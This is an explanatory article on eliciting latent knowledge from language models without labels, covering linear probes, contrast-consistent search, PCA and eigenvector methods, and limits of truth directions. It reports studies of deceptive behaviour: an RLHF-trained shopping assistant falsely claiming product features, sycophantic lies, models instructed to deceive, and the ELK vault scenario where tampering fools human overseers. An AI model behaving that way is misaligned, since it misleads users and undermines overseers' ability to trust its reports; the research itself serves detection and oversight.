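# Eliciting a Language Model's Latent Knowledge Without Labelled Data

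## What a model represents, what it says, and what counts as a label

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting the numbers inside it until it predicts each next word well. Most then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The model computes many intermediate numbers as it produces an answer, and these can carry information that the answer leaves out or contradicts. Researchers call that information "latent knowledge", and the effort to recover it "eliciting latent knowledge". "Knowledge" here means whatever the intermediate numbers encode, whether or not a model knows things in the way people do.

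The usual way to recover such information is to collect correctly labelled examples and train a small classifier on them. The problem is harder when nobody can supply the labels.

### From a question to an answer

Take the question "Are cats mammals?" The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers that is often a few thousand entries long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, so that the vector at the question mark can take in something of "cats" and "mammals". It also has a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, stress that neither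 step overwrites the vector. Both add to it. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector at layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the vector just after the attention step. The vector at one layer and one token position is a hidden state, also known as an activation. A 28-layer model that reads a ten-token question produces 280 of them.

After the final layer, the model multiplies the last position's hidden state by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, called its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, which the model uses to pick the next token. For a yes-or-no question, only the logits of "Yes" and "No" matter much. The logit margin is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". If "Yes" gets 6 and "No" gets 4, the margin is 2 and "Yes" is about 7.4 times as probable as "No" (e²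 ≈ 7.4).

A probe reads the hidden states directly. Researchers run the model on some text, store the hidden states from a chosen layer and position, and fit a small classifier to them while leaving the model itself alone. The usual choice is a linear probe, which computes

p = σ(w·h + b).

Here w·h multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along it a state lies. Alain and Bengio named these classifiers "probes" in 2017, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recounts, and used them to compare what one can decode at different layers of a network.

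Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". If every true statement in a test set is paired with every false one, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the true statement gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The measure doesn't require a cut-off between "true" and "false". A value near 0 is as informative as a value near 1, since it means that the probe ranks the statements backwards.

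A probe's results depend on which token and layer it reads. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, which introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), read the last token at the last layer by default, but sometimes got their best results in the middle of the network. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, ends each whole statement with a full stop, so that the probe reads the same token in the true and false versions. Without the full stop, the probe reads the answer word itself, and the identity of that word produced part of the apparent truth signal. At layer 0, before the models had computed anything, the average AUROC across six models was 0.534 when it should have been 0.500.

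### Why an answer can depart from what the model encodes

Training rewards a model for producing likely or well-liked text, and it rewards truth only when truth makes the text more likely or better liked. Burns and colleagues give the simplest example, a model that imitates human writing. It will learn to imitate human mistakes, including common misconceptions, even if its hidden states separate the mistakes from the facts.

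Human approval is another source. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's preferences between answers and train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if raters tend to favour answers that accept their premises, the reward the model learns from will favour agreement over correctness.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured a strong version of the effect in a simulated shop. They controlled the product data that a shopping assistant built on Llama-3-8b had about the feature a customer wanted. When the data showed that the product lacked the feature, the assistant claimed otherwise in 11.8% of cases before training for user satisfaction and 67.9% after. They also asked the model the question in multiple-choice form, took the probability of the first answer token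 as its "belief", and found that its claims no longer reliably matched these beliefs. They concluded that the model had become indifferent to reporting the truth more than confused about it. Their "belief" is itself an output, though, so the experiment showed a disagreement between two outputs of one model and did not examine its hidden states.

In ordinary models, approval training is also not the only cause of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three openly documented model families on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. Training on preferences raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the earlier stage, in which models learn from example instructions and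 responses.

A model may also give a false answer because it is playing a character who would get the question wrong. A persona is a character or voice that a model takes on. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model learns to simulate many personas from its training text, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character chatbot users talk to. They consider it risky to ascribe beliefs to the model but sensible to ascribe them to the character, just as we can discuss what a character in a novel believes. However, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that taking on a persona only partially shifts a model's internal representation of truth.

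### When nobody can supply the labels

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, named the problem and gave its standard example. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system contains a predictor, which takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if the diamond appears to be in place at the end. However, some plans end with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a picture taped over the lens, and the video still looks fine. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its computation, and the aim is to extract that information.

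Christiano and colleagues show why training a "reporter" to answer questions using the predictor's internal computation may not solve this problem. The reporter is an extra part of the network, trained on cases so simple that people are sure of the answers. One reporter that fits this training data is the direct translator, which converts the predictor's representation of events into human terms. Another is the human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. Both give the same answers on the easy cases, so training error can't distinguish them. They differ only when people are fooled, and those cases have no reliable labels. Worse, if people mislabelled any of the easy cases, the simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces the mistakes.

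The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* restricts the goal of eliciting latent knowledge to "straightforward" questions, whose right answers are unambiguous and known to the model. Even so, for every training strategy the Center had thought of by then, it could describe a case where the strategy would produce bad answers.

In the vault example, labels are missing because nobody knows the answer. A researcher who wants to know what a model has encoded can lack labels even when everyone knows the answer, because a label records only what is true in the world. In Vicidomini, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly completed 64 of 200 prompts from CounterFact, a collection of often obscure facts. That is a lower bound on what it has stored, since a model can store a fact and still continue the sentence some other way. For many of the remaining 136, though, the label "true" probably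 corresponds to nothing in the hidden states. If a probe scores low on such facts, we can't tell from the labels whether the probe is poor or the model never encoded the facts.

### What a probe's accuracy shows

A probe that does well on new examples shows that the property can be read from the hidden states, but this result needs checking because a flexible classifier can do well by memorising. Barez and colleagues recommend a control task, which involves training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. If the difference is small, the probe's own capacity may explain the result. They also warn that a probe can detect something that is only correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech.

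A probe's failure to decode information is weaker evidence about what a model represents than a success would be. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* distinguishes whether information is present from whether a linear probe can decode it, and cites work in which a non-linear probe recovered grammatical structure more accurately than comparable linear probes.

However accurate a probe is, its accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads, because a hidden state can contain information from earlier steps that no later step uses. Testing this requires removing the information and seeing whether the model's answers change. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits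 each hidden state into many separate features, and ranked the features both by their alignment with the probe's direction and by how strongly the model's True/False logit margin responded to them. The two top-200 lists shared 22 features. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing more flipped up to 27%. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped about 6%, compared with 1% for random features. Much of what this probe relied on therefore had little to do with how the model reached its answer.

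That result comes from one probe on one model, and whether it matters depends on the purpose. Readable information is enough for flagging false statements, but explaining why the model answered as it did also requires the intervention.

### How much supervision a method uses

Methods described as working "without labels" do so to different degrees, because they differ considerably in what they implicitly require. The table lists the kinds of help a method may receive, and a method can combine any of them.

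| What the researcher supplies | What someone must know to supply it |
|---|---|
| Plain unlabelled text | Nothing about what is true |
| Contrast pairs: one question completed with two opposite answers | That exactly one of the two answers is right, but not which |
| Condition tags | Which prompt, persona or source produced each hidden state |
| One bit to fix the sign | Which end of a direction means "true" |
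| Labels to choose a layer | The right answers to a set of questions |
| Labels for scoring | The right answers to a separate set of questions |

Condition tags are the least familiar of these. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, a condition tag records that a hidden state arose under the instruction to deceive, but not whether the statement is true. Whether a tag also reveals truth depends on how the data is designed. If one source is always right and another always wrong, the name of the source works as a truth label.

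Vicidomini is unusually exact about where labels enter the method. The method starts from minimal pairs, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and subtracts one hidden state from the other to get a difference vector d for each pair. It then finds the unit vector v that maximizes the sum of (d·v)² over all pairs. Swapping which sentence counts as true turns d into −d but leaves the square unchanged, so scrambling the labels within every pair would not change the direction the method finds.

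It would not, however, determine the direction's sign, because v and −v do equally well. The sign is one bit of information, which Vicidomini takes from labelled training data. That bit is easy to get, but it can be wrong for other kinds of statement. A direction fitted on affirmative statements reached an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, so the sign that was right for affirmative statements was wrong for negated ones.

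According to the paper, labels enter at two points, the choice of sign and the final scoring. The choice of layer is arguably a third, since the method keeps whichever layer scores best on labelled training data. With 29 layers to choose from, one will look good by luck. When Vicidomini shuffled the labels within pairs and reran the whole procedure, the best layer averaged an AUROC of 0.588, where chance is 0.5. The real result, 0.938 on 45 pairs of common facts, is well above 0.588, but a result of 0.6 would not have been.

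All this assumes that the pairs already exist, but a person who pairs "star" with "planet" must know that the Sun is a star and not a planet. Vicidomini therefore calls the construction of the dataset supervised, and claims only that, given the pairs, the direction can be found without labels up to its sign. The contrast pairs that Burns and colleagues use require less knowledge. Anyone can complete "Is 22+59=237?" with "Yes" and then with "No" without doing the sum, and exactly one completion must be right. Only pairs of this kind can be written for questions that nobody can answer.

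Burns and colleagues still used labels in two minor ways. They used them to balance each dataset between the two answers, and when scoring they tried both signs and kept the better one, though they also describe a way to fix the sign without labels in principle. Keeping the better sign slightly inflates a bad probe's accuracy. On 400 test questions, the usual size of their test sets, random guessing would average about 52%.

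## Finding a truth direction from pairs of opposite answers

Even without labels, we know that exactly one of the two answers in a contrast pair is right. Burns and colleagues based CCS on this fact. If a model's hidden states contain a direction along which true and false statements differ, the two answers in every pair should fall on opposite sides of it. The researchers expected few other properties to follow this pattern, so searching for a direction that does might find truth even though no answers are labelled.

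### From questions to centred hidden states

The method starts from a list of yes-or-no questions. The researcher writes each one out twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Other pairs of mutually exclusive answers also work, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. The researcher then runs the model on both texts and stores the hidden state at the last token of each, written h⁺ for the "Yes" version and h⁻ for the "No" version.

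The two states differ because one text is true and the other false, but they also differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". The second difference is a nuisance. A probe that merely detected the word "Yes" would give opposite and confident verdicts on every pair, and its verdicts would have nothing to do with the questions. To remove the effect of the word, Burns and colleagues subtract from each state the average of its own group:

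h̃⁺ = h⁺ − μ⁺ and h̃⁻ = h⁻ − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ is the average of all the "Yes" states and μ⁻ the average of all the "No" states. Whatever the word "Yes" adds to every state in its group is now gone. They also rescale the states, which matters less.

*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that this subtraction relies on about half of the right answers being "Yes". Suppose that along some direction every true statement sits at +1 and every false one at −1. With an even split, each group averages 0 and the subtraction changes nothing. If 90% of the right answers are "Yes", the "Yes" group averages 0.8 and the "No" group −0.8. For a question whose answer is "Yes", the two halves of the pair then move from +1 and −1 to +0.2 and −0.2, so a little noise can swap them. If every right answer is "Yes", both halves move to 0 and can't be told apart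 along this direction.

In tests on film reviews, CCS became considerably worse once the split between the two labels reached about 20/80. In tests of whether one sentence follows from another, this happened at about 10/90. The original experiments couldn't have revealed the problem because their datasets were balanced, and balancing a dataset requires labels. Some safety uses would involve very unbalanced data. For example, if someone asks whether each of thousands of proposed plans would be catastrophic for humanity, the right answer is presumably "no" nearly every time.

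### The loss

CCS applies a linear probe to each centred state and treats the result as the probability that the text is true:

p⁺ = σ(w·h̃⁺ + b) and p⁻ = σ(w·h̃⁻ + b).

Instead of fitting w and b to labelled examples, it chooses them to minimise a loss, which is a penalty computed from the two probabilities alone. The loss has two terms:

consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

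The CCS loss is the sum of these two terms, averaged over all pairs. Here is the calculation for four possible verdicts on a single pair.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The consistency term penalises a probe that classifies both answers as true or both as false. A probe that gives 0.5 to every answer would minimise this term without distinguishing true answers from false ones, so the loss also includes a confidence term that penalises such outputs. The confidence term is not enough by itself, because a probe could minimise it by classifying every statement as false. The sum of the two terms is zero only when the probe gives 1 to one answer and 0 to the other.

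To fit the probe, Burns and colleagues start from a random direction and adjust it step by step to reduce the loss. The result can depend on the starting point, so they do this ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss, a choice that needs no labels. The fitted probe gives two estimates that the answer to a question is "Yes", namely p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. They may not agree exactly, so the final verdict is their average:

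p̃ = ½(p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)).

For the first row of the table this is ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85.

### Which end means "true"

A probe that gives true statements 0.9 and false ones 0.1 has exactly the same loss as a probe that does the reverse, so CCS sorts the questions into two groups without determining which group's answer is "Yes". For the accuracies they reported, Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the better one.

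They also describe a way to use logic to work out which side of the probe is "true" and which is "false". Suppose "Cats are mammals" and "Paris is in Italy" land on opposite sides. If one is in fact true and the other false, then "Cats are mammals and Paris is in Italy" must be false, whichever one is true, so the side it lands on is the "false" side. The same sentence with "or" must be true, which gives a second check. This method works only if the model represents the truth of compound sentences and a probe trained on simple sentences still works on compound ones. Bashkansky and colleagues (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised.

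### What CCS achieved in 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six models, released between 2019 and 2021, on ten datasets. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews, sorting texts by topic, choosing the more likely ending of a story and answering common-sense questions. They mainly compared their method with "zero-shot" answers, where the model's answer is the one it gives the higher probability. Models often lean towards one answer whatever the question, so they also tested a calibrated version, which moves the cut-off on the logit margin until half of the predictions fall on each side. Logistic regression, an ordinary probe trained with labels, served as a ceiling.

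| Method | Average accuracy | Average standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 62.8% | 6.9 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Top principal component of pair differences | 70.1% | 4.1 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% | 2.4 |

These averages leave out T0, whose developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS was more accurate than the models' own answers, and its accuracy depended about half as much on the wording of the prompt as theirs did. The four-point advantage varied by model, with CCS beating calibrated zero-shot by 12.7 points on T5 but trailing it by 2.2 on RoBERTa. Without T5, the average advantage shrinks to about 1.9 points. The labelled probe scored 12.5 points higher than CCS, so the hidden states held a good deal of readable information about the answers that CCS missed.

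Burns and colleagues also tested whether CCS still works when the model gives wrong answers. They put seven absurd questions and answers before each prompt, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon, hoping the model would imitate them and answer the real question wrongly too. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

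Two details weaken this result. A prefix with correct answers had much the same effect, so the nonsense may have lowered accuracy simply because it was unlike the text the model was trained on. If so, the test shows that CCS can withstand confused outputs, but not that it can find the truth when a model's outputs are false. The result also depended on which hidden states CCS used. CCS held up on those of UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the input, but on those of the decoder, which writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as in the model's own answers.

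An appendix gives a cleaner demonstration, using a version of the model DeBERTa trained only to fill in blanked-out words. The prompt named a sentiment before giving the review, so the last token was the end of the review, and the model's output there was unlikely to indicate whether the named sentiment was right. Predictions from that output were 71.6% accurate, while CCS on the hidden states at the same token reached 93.7%. This was one easy dataset, but it shows that hidden states can contain information that the output at the same token barely reflects.

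### The pairs matter more than the loss

The consistency and confidence terms look like the clever part of CCS, since they write properties of truth into the search. A much simpler method gets almost the same results from the same pairs. It takes the difference between the two centred states of each pair,

d = h̃⁺ − h̃⁻,

and applies principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. This direction is called the top principal component. If truth is the main remaining difference between the halves of a pair, d should point one way when "Yes" is right and the opposite way when "No" is right. The differences will then vary most along the truth direction. PCA finds the unit vector w that maximises the sum of (w·d)² over all pairs, and the sign of w·d sorts the questions into two groups. There are no probabilities and no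 random starts.

The clustering algorithm k-means looks for the two groups directly. It starts with two guessed centres, assigns each difference to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Burns and colleagues tried a related search for a direction along which the differences form two tight clumps. It minimises the variance within the clumps divided by the total variance, so a direction doesn't score better just because the numbers along it are large, as it can in PCA. This search averaged 70.2%.

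The top principal component averaged 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS, so CCS's special loss added about one percentage point on these datasets. The principal component reached about 98% of CCS's accuracy and about 95% of its gain over guessing, which gives 50%. Most of the gain over guessing comes from the earlier steps of building the pairs and subtracting the group averages, which remove nearly everything except the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

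A team at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, showed that the agreement is not a coincidence. For any two quantities A and B,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

Let A be the position of a "Yes" state along w and B the position of the matching "No" state. PCA on the differences chooses w to maximise the variance of A − B, which equals Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B). This variance is larger when A and B each vary a lot, so maximising it is similar to the way the confidence term pushes verdicts away from 0.5. It is also larger when A and B have a negative covariance, meaning that one tends to be high when the other is low, which is a form of consistency.

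### When the simple method fails

Some large failures don't show up in the averages. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) tested both methods on nine datasets with Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023. When the hidden state was read at the answer word, the top principal component usually matched CCS. At the full stop after it, the top principal component's accuracy fell to between 51% and 56% on three of the datasets, where CCS typically scored between 92% and 98%. The truth signal was still there, but it was no longer the largest. The second principal component was 97% accurate on statements about which country a city is in, and the fourth was 94% accurate on numerical comparisons.

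One weakness of CCS is that its accuracy depends on its random start. Over 30 starts on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy at the answer word ranged from 49% to 90%. To investigate why, Schouten and Bloem removed one term of the loss at a time, using a symmetric version of the confidence term. On five datasets where full CCS did well, probes trained on confidence alone averaged between 81% and 100% accuracy, while those trained on consistency alone reached only 60% to 70%.

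Probes trained only for consistency did poorly even when the useless answer of 0.5 for everything was blocked by other means. This was surprising, because the confidence term was only supposed to rule out that answer. The probes did poorly because they can easily satisfy the consistency term along a direction where the states barely vary. Every state lands near zero there, so every probability is near 0.5 and each pair adds up to about 1, whether or not the direction has anything to do with truth. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions along which the states vary a lot. This helps when truth is one of the large signals, but it can lead the probe to a different signal when truth is a small one.

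Schouten and Bloem therefore argue for *relative* consistency. The two halves of a pair should cancel when added together, compared with how much the states vary along that direction in the first place. One version of their method comes down to finding the unit vector v that minimises the sum over all pairs of

(v·h̃⁺)(v·h̃⁻).

The product is negative when the two halves lie on opposite sides of zero. This is the PCA criterion without its two variance terms. It has an exact solution, so it needs no random start. At the full stop, it scored 93% or more on all three datasets where the principal component had failed. Where CCS was erratic, the new method usually scored between CCS's best and worst runs.

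The calculation also returns a ranked list of directions, each with a number for how strongly the halves of the pairs oppose each other along it. If one number is much larger than the rest, the pairs probably isolate a single property. On COPA, a dataset about plausible causes and effects, two numbers were much larger than the rest. The top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, and the second gave the right answer 70% of the time, compared with 68% for the best run of CCS.

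EleutherAI had gone the other way and added more terms. Its method, VINC-S, is named after variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. It finds the unit vector w that maximises

wᵀ(αA_conf + βA_inv + γA_cons + σA_sup)w.

Each matrix A scores directions by one criterion, and the Greek letters are the weights. A_conf rewards variance and A_cons rewards negative covariance between the halves of a pair, as in PCA. A_inv penalises directions along which paraphrases of a statement get different scores, because rewording a sentence shouldn't change its truth. A_sup is optional and uses labels to reward a gap between the average scores of true and false statements.

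This problem also has an exact solution. If A is the weighted sum of the matrices, setting the derivative of wᵀAw − λ(wᵀw − 1) to zero gives Aw = λw. This makes w an eigenvector of A, a vector that A only scales or flips. For a unit eigenvector, the quantity to maximise, wᵀAw, equals λ, so the best w is the eigenvector with the largest λ.

The extra terms helped little. EleutherAI tested the method on twelve models, each fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly when "Alice" did. The team fitted probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard ones with "Bob". Averaged over all layers, the best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.611 for PCA on pair differences and 0.63 for the difference between average true and average false states, which uses labels. The team called the empirical side of the project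 "largely unsuccessful".

In these tests the variance term helped and the consistency term hurt, whereas Schouten and Bloem got good results from the consistency term alone. Schouten and Bloem tested on new examples from the same dataset, while EleutherAI tested on harder questions in a context that induced errors, and found only small differences throughout. No single objective seems best for every purpose. The labelled method's 0.63 also suggests that missing labels were not the main obstacle in that experiment.

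### The singular-vector axis

Vicidomini's method from July 2026, introduced in the previous section, is close to PCA on pair differences but leaves out the centring. The axis maximises a sum of squares over the pairs, so swapping the labels within a pair doesn't change it. Centring would make the axis depend on the labels, because swapping them changes the average difference vector that centring subtracts. The method can skip centring because both sentences in a pair end in the same full stop. In pairs that end in "Yes" and "No", the difference between those two words would outweigh everything else. The singular-vector axis therefore avoids the assumption that half the answers are "Yes", but it needs pairs that only someone who knows the facts can write.

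Pairs with longer difference vectors contribute more to the sum and could dominate it. Vicidomini tested for this on four models by rescaling every difference to the same length. The new axis was almost parallel to the old one, with a cosine of at least 0.966, where 1 means the same direction.

A labelled probe separates true from false statements better than the single axis does. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the axis had an AUROC of 0.938 on common facts and the probe 0.989, while on the more obscure facts of CounterFact the axis had 0.792 and the probe 0.854. When Vicidomini mixed CounterFact with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the axis's AUROC fell to 0.638 and the probe's only to 0.841. The probe could still read the information, but a single dominant direction no longer captured it well. Across 14 models on CounterFact alone, the gap between axis and probe ranged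 from 0.007 to 0.150.

### How far one truth direction reaches

All these methods return a single direction, so it matters whether a model has a single direction to find. In encouraging early results from Burns and colleagues, CCS often did about as well when fitted on one dataset and tested on another as when fitted and tested on the same one. Probes fitted on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly above the 71.2% for CCS without transfer. However, the researchers centred each new dataset on its own averages, which gave the probe some help in adapting to each task.

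Later studies have mostly used probes trained on labelled data, so a lack of labels can't explain their failures. Negation was the first serious problem. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated statements about the same facts. Transfer failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, worked on four for Llama-3.1-8B, and worked on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They concluded that more capable models represent truth more consistently, but they set a low threshold for success, counting any AUROC above 0.5.

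The choice of layer may explain part of this pattern. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the negation test at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on affirmative statements ranked some negated ones almost perfectly backwards. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. At layer 7, a direction that flips with negation accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance, and a direction unaffected by negation for about 9%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and after that the unaffected direction accounted for more. Bao and colleagues had read the 8B models' activations at layers 12 and 13, close to where the two directions were equal, so some of the failures they attributed to the model might have disappeared a few layers later.

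Probes also work less well on harder tasks. Poulis and colleagues tested them on tasks of increasing difficulty built from the same facts about cities. Probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" transferred well to negations and to statements that join two such facts with "and", but not to statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. Even training on the harder task gave an AUROC of only about 0.75, and performance began to break down with lists of three cities. Results for arithmetic were similar. Probes did well on sums with one operation, but a probe trained on two operations reached only about 0.65 on three.

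This could be because the model works out whether such a statement is true but doesn't store the result along a line, or because it never works it out, which would leave nothing for any probe to find. The study controlled for knowledge of the cities, but its main tests did not establish whether the model could count them correctly when asked. Vicidomini advises checking that a model can do a task before studying how its hidden states represent the result, and that advice applies here.

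The prompt also affects the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" The directions for the two formats had little in common, and probes trained on bare statements often failed on statements that followed the question. Adding the question also improved transfer in some cases. Probes trained on arithmetic worked almost perfectly on simple facts with the question, but not without it. Models apparently represent truth more uniformly when they have just been asked to judge a statement.

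In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried to reconcile the conflicting results. They trained labelled probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. But all five probes scored barely above chance (an AUROC of around 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one, including sycophancy.

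They argue from this that directions of different generality exist together. If so, a probe that fails to transfer from its training domain has picked up a narrow direction, but a general one may still exist. They then looked for narrow directions by removing the general ones from the hidden states and training again on each domain separately. The resulting probes were accurate on their own domain and close to chance on the others.

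It is harder to tell whether the general direction reflects a single representation of truth or a combination of several. Suppose facts vary along one direction and sycophantic lies along another at right angles to it. A probe that adds the two directions together could classify both kinds of example, even though the model has no shared representation of truth. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility, and one of their experiments on a smaller model is consistent with it. Pushing the hidden states along narrow directions usually slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, but pushing them along the general direction reduced it. They also warn that a probe trained on many kinds of deception may still miss a new kind, which would be odd if the probe had found truth in general.

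The joint probe needed labelled examples from every domain, which a search without labels doesn't have. Mixing domains without labels can instead lead the search to a feature other than truth. When Vicidomini combined affirmative pairs with negated ones, the top axis of the differences had a cosine of 0.959 with the direction for whether a sentence contained a negation, and 0.157 with the general truth direction. The truth direction was still present in the same hidden states. When Vicidomini constructed it using labels, it classified new negated statements with an AUROC of 0.954.

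## Why a search without labels returns the most salient feature

Without the negated sentences, Vicidomini's search would not have returned negation instead of truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argued that the problem is more fundamental, because the CCS loss doesn't favour truth over other yes-or-no properties of the questions. Among the properties that satisfy the loss, the search tends to return the most salient one, meaning the one that accounts for most of the variation in the hidden states.

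### Any yes-or-no property can reach the lowest loss

Take any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. For instance, h could be 1 when the question has an even number of letters and 0 when it has an odd number. Now define a probe that copies the rule:

p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h.

"Is Paris in Italy?" has 14 letters, so this probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0. Both terms of the CCS loss are zero, for this question and every other:

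consistency loss = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.

Both terms are squares, so no probe can have a lower loss. The final prediction is p̃ = ½(h + (1 − (1 − h))) = h, so the probe sorts the questions only by their number of letters.

This proves the first theorem of Farquhar and colleagues, that for every yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe reaches the optimal loss and sorts the questions by that property. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to answer ten yes-or-no questions, and each has a probe with zero loss.

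A real CCS probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, because the function σ only approaches those values. The second theorem deals with this. Start with any probe and any set of verdicts you would like it to give instead. On each question where the two disagree, replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, become 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss stays at 0.01, since the two probabilities miss a total of 1 by the same amount as before, but the verdict goes from 0.85 to 0.15. The original confidence term would change, because it rewards only probabilities near 0. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use a symmetric version that also rewards probabilities near 1:

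min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)².

This is 0.01 both before and after the swap. Any probe therefore has a counterpart with the same loss and whatever verdicts we choose.

The theorems don't determine which probe training finds in practice. They cover probes of any form, whereas a CCS probe is linear and can only sort questions by something that the hidden states encode along a direction. If the hidden states don't encode whether a question has an even number of letters, no linear probe can follow that rule. Which of the properties that a linear probe can follow is found depends on the model, the prompt, the probe's starting point and the way training adjusts the probe. Experiments are therefore needed to establish whether CCS finds truth, and when it does, the loss alone can't explain why.

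### Banana and Shed

Farquhar and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In the first experiment, each contrast pair consisted of two prompts with the same film review, one stating that its sentiment was "positive" and the other that it was "negative". In a modified version, they added "Banana" to the end of both prompts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to the end of both prompts in the rest. They then fitted CCS, PCA on pair differences and k-means, each from 50 random starts.

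All three methods predicted sentiment well with ordinary prompts, but their accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, when the words were added. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by "Banana" and "Shed" instead, and a substantial number of the CCS runs did so with 100% accuracy. A probe trained with labels could still recover the sentiment from the hidden states, but sentiment was no longer the largest signal in them.

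This result is puzzling at first. Since both texts in a pair end in the same word, the word should cancel when we subtract one hidden state from the other. The likely explanation is that the model also represents how the label and the added word combine. Suppose that the hidden states take these values along some direction:

| | Followed by "Banana" | Followed by "Shed" |
|---|---|---|
| "positive" | +1 | −1 |
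| "negative" | −1 | +1 |

Each row averages zero, so centring changes nothing. The two halves of every pair lie on opposite sides of zero, as CCS requires, and their order distinguishes "Banana" from "Shed". This kind of combination is called an "exclusive or" (XOR).

In a contrast pair, truth depends on both the label and the question. The label "positive" is true after a good review and false after a bad one, and "negative" is the reverse. A search for this pattern will also accept the same kind of combination between the label and any other property that splits the questions in two, provided the model represents that combination.

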